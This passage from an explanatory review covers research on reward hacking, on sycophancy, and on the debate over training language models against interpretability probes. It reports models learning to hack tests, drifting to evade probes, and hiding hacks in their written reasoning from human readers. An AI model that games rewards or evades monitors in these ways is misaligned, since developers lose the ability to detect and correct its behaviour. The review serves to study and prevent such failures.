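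Easier problems helped even without a monitor, with 60% of runs learning to hack, compared with all runs on the hard problems. Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and other changes, which reduced sycophancy in medical chats by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of training without the loophole. When they rewarded the model for writing detailed biographies, an improved judge reduced hallucination by 86 points, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9. They stress that no method fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

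### Should training use the tools meant for checking?

Many safety researchers object to this approach because they want interpretability tools to remain an independent check on the finished model. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's classic 2022 argument that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the most forbidden technique."

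Suppose that 20 of 100 trained models hack, and that a probe detects 18 of them without false alarms. A developer who uses the probe only for checking can discard those 18, leaving 82 models, of which 2 hack. If the developer instead trains against the probe, perhaps 10 of the 20 stop hacking and the other 10 hack in ways the probe misses. Fewer models hack than before, but all 100 pass the check, including the 10 that still hack.

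The argument intensified in 2026 over a method from Goodfire. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used probes to reward a language model for retracting or correcting claims it had probably made up. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so changes in the trained model's activations couldn't affect the reward. The complete system hallucinated 58% less, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims initially. The rest depended on probes that flagged claims for correction as the model wrote.

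In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published early that year, Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe makes the probe useless. But it reports that the probes in the hallucination work still worked on the trained model, and it proposes training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. It acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so they could fail together.

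*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, an essay from July 2026, gives the most detailed defense of training on activations. It argues that all alignment training optimizes some imperfect measure, and that there is no reason to rule out activations in advance if designers keep other measures, uncorrelated with the one they train on, to check the result. According to the essay, probes are safer to train on than written reasoning, partly because developers can hold some probes back and train new ones later. Training pressure on written reasoning can hide hacks from human readers, as the Gemini 4 Argon incident later illustrated.

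The essay also argues that the outcome depends on whether the model has an honest way to earn the reward. It cites one study in which strong enough penalties produced honest models that passed as many tests as models with no incentive to hack. In another study, models learned to evade a probe, but they were rewarded for the behavior the probe detected, so they could not earn the reward honestly.

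Byrnes agrees completely with the critics about straightforward training of this kind on language models. However, he defends research on more brain-like systems, in which the reward would shape the system's goals but not the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads. In a later correction, he added that such a system could still repeat a deceptive plan if it happened to find one that the tool missed.

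The November experiments support parts of both cases. The drifting probes of Wong and colleagues weaken the defenders' claim that using a probe only through the reward is fairly safe. In the Countdown experiment, though, the original probe mostly kept working when used this way, possibly because honest success was easy on Countdown and rare on the hard programming problems. That explanation would fit the essay's argument and the rebound Wu and Tang observed. Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their mostly favorable results will hold for the largest models and longer training.

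### What the designers have to know

Unlike a targeted penalty, a simplicity penalty doesn't require designers to know the shortcut in advance. But it works only if the shortcut is more complex than the intended solution, and designers can't check that for a shortcut they haven't identified.

Designers who know the shortcut have other options, such as retraining the final layer on balanced images. They also have to name every important shortcut, because penalizing one cue might push a network toward another, as happened on the UrbanCars dataset.

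Automation may reduce how much people need to know about the unwanted concept to penalize it. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, a tube used to treat it. A language model inspected features from inside the image network and picked out those that looked like irrelevant cues, including drains, electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several versions of a penalty on relying on these cues matched or exceeded the balanced result.

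The process wasn't fully automatic, because the researchers still used knowledge of the drains. They calculated the directions from 600 X-rays balanced by disease and drain, and they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so small differences between methods are unreliable.

A penalty can also be general without favoring simplicity. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* tries to preserve how the model represents the task by applying a KL penalty only to its predictions of the words in the prompt, which leaves its answers free to change. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking rates of up to 100%, the penalty kept the rates below 3% without targeting any specific hack.
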